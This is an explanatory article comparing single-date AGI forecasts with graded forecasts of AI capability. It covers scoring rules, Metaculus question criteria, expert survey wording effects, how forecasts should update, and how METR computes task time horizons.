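# Do graded forecasts of AI capability work better than a single date for AGI?

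## What is the difference between an AGI date and a graded forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. An AGI date is a forecast of when a system that meets some definition of AGI will first exist. A graded forecast estimates how capable AI will be by a given time, such as the end of next year. The estimate can be a capability level, a test score, the length of task AI will be able to finish, or the share of some body of work it will be able to do.

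The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains both an AGI date and graded forecasts from the same people. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. It asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in which year. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

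The institute also asked how long a software task the best AI system would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its public record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks, then, there was evidence to check the graded forecast against, while nothing that happened in that time could have confirmed or refuted the 2050 date.

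### Four ways to grade

Named levels are the kind of graded forecast closest to how people ordinarily talk about AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known scheme, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", in *Position* and compared it to the numbered levels of automation in self-driving cars. They rate a system separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it performs that well.

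| Level | Performance bar | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | human crowdwork (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
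| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is judged against that of fluent, literate people. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. ChatGPT was therefore at Level 1 in September 2023, although Morris and colleagues thought its short essays were already at Level 2. A forecast in this form might be "Level 3, general, by the end of 2028". Settling it would require a list of tasks and a pass mark, and the scheme has neither. Morris and colleagues expected the pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably below 100%, and left the number as an open research question.

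Test scores supply the number that a graded forecast needs. Most come from a single benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a percentage meant to cover general intelligence as a whole. It assigns 10% of the total to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of ability testing. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. A score of 100% means AGI, defined as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The score rests on task descriptions with examples rather than an automatic test, and Hendrycks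 and colleagues accept that different graders could publish different totals for the same system.

The institute's 2026 question uses a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. It describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system runs. Unlike a percentage, it has no upper limit, at least in principle.

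Finally, a graded forecast can predict a task share, which is the fraction of a defined set of work tasks that AI can complete to a stated standard. The institute's definition of AGI already includes a task share, with a cut-off of 90%. If we remove the cut-off and fix the year instead, the AGI-date question becomes a graded one that asks on what share of non-physical work tasks AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional by 2030.

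### The same probabilities, read two ways

That conversion works in general, and the reason is simple enough to prove in a few lines. Let X(t) be the highest level that AI has reached by time t, on some scale, and let T be the first time at which X reaches a bar x. X is a record, so it never falls. If AI reached the bar at or before t, the record at t must still be at x or above. And if the record at t is at x or above, there must have been a first time it got there, no later than t. The two statements describe one event, so they have one probability:

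P(T ≤ t) = P(X(t) ≥ x)

Reliability engineers use this identity to schedule repairs. *Maintenance policy for a system with a weighted linear combination of degradation processes* (2024) equates the chance that wear has crossed a critical level by time t with the chance that wear at time t is at or above that level.

A date question fixes x and leaves t open. A graded question fixes t and leaves x open. Imagine a forecaster with the following beliefs about the record 80% time horizon:

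| Record horizon | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 4 hours | 35% | 70% | 85% |
| at least 8 hours | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| at least 16 hours | 2% | 15% | 30% |

The middle row shows when AI might reach 8 hours, and the middle column shows how far AI might have come by the end of 2028. They share the 30% cell, which is the chance that AI will reach 8 hours by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. An expert who answers 2030 is also saying that there is an even chance of a record of 8 hours or more at the end of that year.

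The condition that X never falls matters because, without it, P(T ≤ t) can be larger than P(X(t) ≥ x), but never smaller, since AI may have reached x and then fallen below it by time t. A best-so-far score meets this condition by construction, although the published number can still change when someone finds a mistake, as METR did in March 2026. The institute's AGI definition is less certain to meet this condition, because it requires the system to be on sale below a certain price, and a company can withdraw a product or raise its price.

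Real forecasters also don't follow the identity very well. The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked machine learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways. One version gave a fixed number of years (10, 20, 50) and asked for a probability, while the other gave a fixed probability and asked for the number of years. Both versions read along a single row of the table, so they should produce the same curve. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a larger survey from 2023, found that people given fixed years made later forecasts than people given fixed probabilities. If wording can change the answer within one row, using the identity to convert someone's date into a level will carry over that error.

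### Why AGI does not fit the identity

All of this assumes that someone has defined X and decided where x lies. No definition of AGI is accepted by everyone, and small differences in x can change the forecast greatly. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level performance on all tasks by 2047, and of human-level performance in all occupations by 2116. The two thresholds sound almost the same, but the dates are 69 years apart. Confusion among respondents may explain part of the gap, but a forecaster asked only about "AGI" has even less to go on than they did.

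Definitions of AGI also set quite different thresholds. Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's charter definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Level 4 of their scheme, but thought most of the older academic definitions fit Level 2. Even the institute's own post uses two thresholds. The main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes the same question as one about outperforming *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

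In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They propose comparing each AI system with a representative sample of adults on each faculty separately, which produces a profile rather than a single score. The possible standards for AGI they discuss include beating the sample's median on all ten faculties, reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, and matching the best person in the sample on every one. Each standard would give AGI a different date.

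Adding up the scores doesn't remove the choice of what counts as AGI either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could have an AGI score of 90% but score zero on long-term memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia. Whether that system is nearly AGI depends on whether the bar is a total of 90% or a minimum score for every ability. They call their equal weights one reasonable configuration among many, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

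Once someone picks a rule for turning a profile into a yes or a no, the profile determines an AGI date, but separate forecasts for each faculty aren't enough to predict it. Suppose the rule is that all ten faculties must clear a bar, so the AGI date is when the last one does. If a forecaster gives each faculty a 90% chance of clearing its bar by 2030, the chance that all ten do could be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on how their progress is correlated. If they were independent, it would be about 35%. To narrow that range, the forecaster also needs a view about which faculties tend to advance together.

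Fixing the tests in advance helps up to a point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival AGI definitions, says the approach based on human ability tests has a structure that nobody can quietly narrow after seeing how a system performs. It also says the definition leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. Two honest judges could watch the same system pass the same tests and disagree about that. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its panel decide, which gives the question a definite answer but makes it partly a forecast of what the panel will think.

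### How to mark a forecast

A forecast can be scored once its question resolves, meaning that someone declares what happened. The most intuitive standard is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always giving the long-run average, which is uninformative, so a good score also has to depend on how well the forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

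The Brier score for a forecast on a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is also a *proper* scoring rule, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If you believe an event has probability q and report p, your expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so reporting any other probability worsens your expected score.

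The log score, which is also proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The 60% forecast scores 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most when a near-certain forecast is wrong. If a forecast gives 1% to an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while its log score is 4.6. If it gives the event 0%, its log score is infinite.

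Graded forecasts usually concern a quantity, and a forecaster may have a whole spread of probability over it. The standard mark for that is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains, it is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every possible x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

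Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be x or less, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For a horizon in hours, the score is also in hours. If the forecaster gives a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

Surveys often collect only a few quantiles, such as a median and an 80th percentile, which can be scored with pinball loss. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) defines the loss for a forecast z of the quantile at level τ as (1{y ≤ z} − τ)(z − y), where y is the outcome. If your 80th percentile is 5 hours and the outcome is 4 hours, the loss is 0.2. If the outcome is 6 hours, the loss is 0.8, because an outcome above your 80th percentile is supposed to be rare. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial risk, states that the CRPS is twice the average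 pinball loss over all quantile levels.

Any of these rules could also score an AGI-date forecast once AGI arrives. Until then, each year that ends without AGI resolves one more question, "Will AGI arrive by the end of this year?", as no. That worsens the scores of people who expected AGI early and barely affects anyone else's. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 will score as well for decades as someone who thinks it will never arrive.

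A single resolved question is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecast of 70% expresses uncertainty, but each question has only one outcome, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) stress in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, in Metaculus Journal, simulates tournaments between a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and rivals whose forecasts contain random error. A rival who is off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beats the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. A rival with twice as much error wins about 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill is statistically significant in fewer than half of the runs.

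The simulation also understates how many questions it takes to compare forecasters, because its questions are independent. Questions about AI scores in the same year are correlated, since one strong new model can raise scores on half a dozen benchmarks at once, so twenty resolved questions may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. An AGI-date question will resolve only once, and *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, from FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues work, estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

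With enough questions, the Brier score can also show why one forecaster beats another. Bosse and colleagues tested several AI models on 1,499 questions and split each average score into a calibration error, a credit for telling apart events that would and wouldn't happen, and a remainder that depends only on how often the events happened. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, with an error of 0.015 against 0.018, but scored worse overall, 0.155 against 0.149, because it was not as good at telling the events apart.

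### Clean resolution, accuracy and usefulness

A forecast should be about a question that resolves cleanly, and it should be accurate and useful. A question resolves cleanly if people who disagree about AI would still agree on what happened. Nobody can judge the forecast's accuracy until then. A forecast is useful if somebody would make a better decision with it than without it, and an accurate forecast isn't necessarily useful.

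Forecasting questions are hard to resolve cleanly even outside AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose staff write questions with care, has historically had to annul about 8% of them. A question can also resolve cleanly without being useful. Bosse and colleagues list "unambiguously resolvable" and "decision-relevant" as separate criteria for a good question, and they note that the second depends on who is deciding. One of their questions, whether the Haas team would finish the 2025 Formula 1 season with at least 55 points, resolves cleanly, but very few people need the answer. Time horizons have a less obvious version of this problem. Even if a forecast of an 8-hour horizon turns out exactly right, a software firm still won't know whether it can hand over a day of its engineers' work, because, as METR warns, its tasks are tidier than real jobs and need much less background knowledge.

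A forecast might be useful even though nobody can grade it yet. A student choosing a ten-year training path could reasonably care whether AGI is more likely in 2032 or 2060, even if the definition is slightly vague. But Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is scheduled to resolve in December 2199, so the student will have to judge the forecast by its reasoning.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives some early evidence on whether people who do well on graded questions also give more trustworthy AGI dates. The project, a group that forecasts AI development, had asked for both kinds of forecast in an earlier round about progress in 2025, which ranked 413 forecasters. Their combined forecasts were about right for benchmark scores but too low for AI companies' revenue growth, which could be graded just as clearly. Their median date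 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The project says the accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for that date. But people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later, so a year of graded results gave no reason to prefer either group's date.

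## How well have AGI-date questions worked?

No question asking when AGI will arrive has yet resolved to a date. The best known is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which had about 1,800 forecasters by October 2026. It doesn't try to define AGI in general. It lists feats that a "weakly general" system must perform, each of them easy for a typical university-educated person. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the rules. One system has to:

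- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

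The system must also be "unified", meaning it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees during the game. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developer would resolve the question.

### Four tests and one system

In a Turing test, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to both at the same time for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Llama 3.1, with the same prompt, was picked 56% of the time. The rates for the two baselines were 23% for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and 21% for GPT-4o.

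Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions more closely and got the opposite result. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants also needed more than five minutes to decide, so short time limits may have helped the machines in other experiments. This suggests that the length of the conversation matters a lot, but it doesn't refute the GPT-4.5 result, because the study used the older GPT-4.

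The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, had longer conversations. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from 2023, describes the format used up to 2018. Four judges each questioned every finalist alongside a human for 25 minutes, and a program needed to fool half of them to win silver. The post argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The program must also hide knowledge that people rarely have, since giving the exact population of Norway from memory could reveal that it isn't human.

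Even a perfect imitation would often lose under these rules. If the judges can't tell the program from a person, each has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, and the chance that at least two of four do so is 11/16, or about 69%. "Reliably" passing therefore can't mean winning the medal every time, and the question doesn't otherwise define it. Metaculus' administrators have said they read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. That rules out some easy versions but leaves open how long the test should be and how many judges it should have.

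Nobody can settle the matter at the Loebner Prize itself, because the organisers dropped the traditional format after 2018 and the prize was defunct by 2020, without ever having awarded a silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened more than a year later. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 and about a 10% chance of a medal within the first four weeks. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous in March 2025. The weakly general AI question has survived the end of the prize only because it asks for a test *of the type* that would win, so someone has to judge which tests are similar enough.

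The Winograd and SAT criteria are easier to judge. A Winograd schema is a sentence whose pronoun takes some common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out which object is too big. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd criterion, GPT-4 with meeting the SAT one and GPT-4.5 with passing a Loebner-type test, leaving only the Atari game.

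The credit to GPT-3 looks generous. OpenAI reported that it scored just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on WinoGrande, the larger and harder set that the question gives as an example. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. It would be surprising if the best systems of late 2026 couldn't clear 90%, but resolving the question requires an actual result.

On SAT mathematics, OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in 2023, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But the Metaculus rules at the time also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably contains more than that, and nobody outside the company can check. Metaculus later dropped the limit, which made the criterion much easier to judge but meant that earlier forecasts now applied to a slightly different event.

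That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects keys and avoids traps in an underground temple. The game gives points so rarely that an AI system learning by trial and error gets almost no feedback. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) gave an earlier method, Go-Explore, 60 million frames to explore the game, or about 278 hours. Go-Explore also restores saved states of the game to return to a promising spot without playing its way back, and the question doesn't seem to allow this.

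Wayfarer, an agent that learns only from the screen and from one continuous stream of play, comes closer to the intended test. Lintunen and Machado (2026) report in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that it beats all other single-stream agents on ten especially hard Atari games, with some of its largest gains on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A high score in that game doesn't show that an agent has explored everything, because a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms.

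Neither of these agents can hold a conversation, so neither could meet the criteria however well it played the game. The obvious candidates are general-purpose language models, which can already do most of the other tasks. But the rules don't specify how much help such a model may have. Its training data probably includes walkthroughs of the game, and it isn't clear whether following one counts as learning to play. The model might also write a program like Wayfarer, train it and have it play. The "unified" clause is meant to exclude systems cobbled together from parts, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether it excludes an AI that builds its own parts.

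The question was still open in late 2026 for fairly mundane reasons. Existing systems could probably meet two of the four criteria. One depends on how strictly the rules of a defunct contest are read, and one requires mastering a video game within 100 hours, which few developers have a commercial reason to do. A credible statement from a developer would be enough to resolve the question, so its staying open suggests that no developer has made one covering all four criteria.

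A looser claim to have reached AGI wouldn't help resolve the question. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to "the AGI era". He did not formally declare that the company had built AGI, and the phrase doesn't show whether the model meets the Atari game criterion or any other.

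### The stronger question and its model car

Metaculus opened a more demanding question about the first "general" AI system in August 2020. Its Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human. The system must also answer questions across many academic fields, solve interview-level programming problems with at least 90% accuracy on the first try and, given suitable robotic hardware, follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent. Metaculus says a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the car, so the word "reliably" causes fewer problems here than in the weaker question.

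The academic criterion uses MMLU, a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Leading language models have averaged above 90% on it since about 2024. The rules originally required a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject, but Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records that only the average remained by March 2026. As with the SAT limit, forecasts made before and after the change are about different events.

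The car is the most important difference between the two questions because it makes the date depend on robotics, where progress could be much slower than in language. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) starts to test whether language models' strengths carry over to robotics by giving several models control of a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and various simulated bodies. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all office work by 2028 but to remain clumsy with small plastic parts until 2035 should answer 2035 to the question that includes the car, and it would be a mistake to read that answer as their date for AGI in the ordinary sense.

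Metaculus also has a separate question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025, seven months after Jones and Bergen published their five-minute result, the median forecast was May 2029. Forecasters evidently didn't think that passing the five-minute test meant AI could already pass the longer one.

### Checking dates that have not resolved

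The simplest indirect way to judge the forecasts is to look at predicted dates that have passed. In about 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI. Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records a Metaculus median of October 18, 2025. Both dates passed with the question still open.

This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. A median gives AGI only an even chance of arriving by that date, so about half of such dates should pass without it. In December 2024 the crowd gave a 25% chance by September 10, 2025, and in July 2025 it gave a 25% chance by December 28, 2025. Those dates passed too, but events with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four. One bettor on the Manifold market had bet against weak AGI in 2025 because of the question's wording, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the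 "unified" requirement, rather than because of a view about AI progress in general.

As of October 26, 2026, the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast was September 23, 2026, more than a month in the past. Taken literally, this meant the crowd saw a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already been publicly described. That could be a reasonable forecast, because the rules date the resolution to the first public description of the system, even if the judges only accept it later. Or some people may not have updated their forecasts. An outsider can't tell which, and so can't tell whether the crowd disagrees about when a qualifying system will arrive or about whether one already exists.

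A second check is whether forecasts on related questions are consistent. On the same day in October 2026, the median for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the median delay from there to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding them puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the stronger AGI question. A year earlier, the same sum gave July 2030, almost three years before the stronger question's median of June 2033. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and only 357 people had answered the question about the delay. Superintelligence could also arrive before robots dexterous enough to meet the stronger question's criteria. But a reader who took "general AI" at face value would find it strange to expect superintelligence before general AI.

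### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Expert surveys test consistency more cleanly, because researchers can randomly assign people different wordings of a question. The research group AI Impacts did this in its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered one about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't affect the answers.

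Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the respondents' 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 10% dates were closer, at 2027 and 2037. Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the gap can't be due to optimists answering one and pessimists the other.

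The gap appeared in other years too. In the group's 2016 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, and at all jobs within about 120. In 2022 the two dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. People who got the version about occupations first had to estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then think about which job would be automated last. Thinking about concrete hard cases may have made the whole goal seem more distant. People may also have read "every task" as "most tasks", but thought of priests and professional athletes when they read "every occupation".

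The change in wording moved the answer by more than most of the disagreements that people use these surveys to settle, and neither date is clearly the respondents' real view. But both dates moved in the same direction between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. A survey that keeps the same wording can therefore be a better guide to how expert opinion is changing than to what experts believe at any one time.

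### Forecasters who argue with each other

If AGI dates rest on evidence, people who share their evidence should move closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly tested this. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity over the next century. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. They wrote out their reasons for others to read.

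One XPT question asked for the date of a unified AI system that met criteria much like those on Metaculus, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and strong performance on questions from many fields. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, the median superforecaster gave Bostrom's affirmation about a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. It is too early to judge the 2030 forecast, but the XPT's questions about benchmarks have resolved and give an earlier indication of how well the participants understood the pace of progress.

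Months of discussion did little to bring AI experts and superforecasters closer together on the dangers of AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. This disagreement is about more than AGI dates, since two people can agree on the date and disagree about what happens next. But it suggests that the participants' views rested on broad assumptions that a few months of argument couldn't change. If so, the median date from any panel depends heavily on who is on it, including whether they are superforecasters or AI experts.

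### How a forecast should move

Looking at a forecast's history is another way to test it, even if AGI never arrives. The table shows the recorded medians for both Metaculus questions over time.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| about 2022 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| about 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
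| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 is p today and will be p′ next month, after some news. The news might push it up or down, but the average of p′ over all the news that could arrive, weighted by how likely each piece is, has to equal p:

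E[p′ | what is known today] = p

If the average were higher than p, the forecaster would already have reason to expect AGI sooner and should raise p now. A rational forecast can therefore change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from what the forecaster already knows. Ten monthly changes of the same size, each as likely to be up as down, have only about a 1 in 500 chance of all going the same way.

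A long drift in one direction therefore suggests that people are reacting too slowly. They see a surprising result, move part of the way, and then move a bit further each month as they get used to it. One large jump after big news doesn't suggest this. The fall from 2042 to 2026 in about a year could be a reasonable response to much better language models, or it could be a series of updates that were each too small. Two data points a year apart aren't enough to tell which.

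The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, which should tend to drift later as time passes without AGI. For example, a forecaster might think that weakly general AI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, with a median two years away. That implies a chance of about 29% a year. If ten months pass without it, the forecaster has no reason to change that rate, so the median is still two years away and the predicted date is ten months later. The Metaculus crowd's median moved this way between December 2024 and October 2025, from December 2026 to October 2027. The forecaster in the example would have had a 75% chance of making the same shift while being consistent, so the shift doesn't show that the crowd was just postponing its prediction.

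The changes in the stronger question's forecast are harder to justify. Its median moved 38 months later between February and October 2025, far more than the eight months that passed can explain, and then 31 months earlier over the following year. If we interpolate linearly between the crowd's quartiles, the probability of general AI by April 2030 was 50% in February 2025, about 33% in October 2025 and about 44% in October 2026. A large change that mostly reverses is reason to suspect that people overreacted to something, though a rational forecaster could also move this much after important news in both directions.

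Individual forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows researchers who have published at least two AGI forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved them later and only one, Benjamin Todd, moved them earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier again. The post's author admits to having a hunch about the direction of the next update, and recognises that this is a reason to update immediately.

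The dozen people who moved their forecasts in the same direction were all reading the same news, though, so their shifts aren't a dozen separate signs of irrationality. The Metaculus crowd also grew from about 20 people to 747 by the time of The Decoder's report, and then to more than 1,800. Its median may have moved because members changed their minds or because people with different views joined. The median could therefore drift predictably for years even if every individual were rational.

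### Why people still ask

The best argument for questions like these is that a narrow system would struggle to meet a long list of criteria. Go-Explore can get through Montezuma's Revenge but can't read an exam, and GPT-4 does well on the exam but couldn't fool the judges in Temtsin and colleagues' experiment. A system that had beaten one benchmark might be good at nothing else, but one that met all four of the weaker question's criteria would at least have to combine conversation, common sense, mathematics and learning from pixels.

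This protection is only partial. The rules allow a developer to train one network specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas, chat with suspicious strangers and one Atari game. That system would pass as unified because the same network would do everything, but it would be no more general than before. Nobody seems to have built such a system, and until someone does, the list works roughly as its author intended. The stronger question would be considerably harder to game because it combines a two-hour conversation with a physical assembly task.

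Combining criteria also means that one awkward item can hold up the whole question while everything people cared about changes, because the last criterion to be met sets the date. When forecasters could forecast the Turing test by itself, in Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 of them put it at 60%. The combined date doesn't show whether forecasters are waiting for better conversation or for someone to connect a system to an Atari emulator.

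Changes in the median also carry some information, even if its level is hard to interpret. Its fall from 2050 to 2026 reflects how much language models surprised people who follow AI closely. An annual benchmark question can't easily produce a six-year record like this, because it closes and is replaced by one with a higher bar. The record's value depends on forecasters answering the question as written, which they may not always do. In May 2023 the crowd gave a 25% chance that a system would meet every criterion by July 2024, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes as hard to imagine. If many forecasters were really answering "when will AI feel general?", the median is better evidence of the mood among people who follow AI than of when a system will meet all the criteria.

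## Do benchmarks and time horizons settle questions more cleanly?

A graded question gives forecasters less room to answer a different question. Suppose the question is "What will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR has published by the end of 2026?" The answer is a number on a web page, so nobody has to decide whether a chatbot's conversation was humanlike enough. But METR gets that number from a long series of measurements and modelling choices, and it has changed several of them since 2025. How cleanly the question resolves depends on how much those choices affect the number.

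### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The calculation starts with a set of tasks, and the set METR used for most of 2026 has 228. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 are mostly longer problems from a collection called HCAST, and five are machine learning research problems from another called RE-Bench. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

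METR then times skilled professionals on the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single very slow attempt has less influence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. The professionals start each task with no background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

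Next, an AI system attempts every task several times. METR assumes that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

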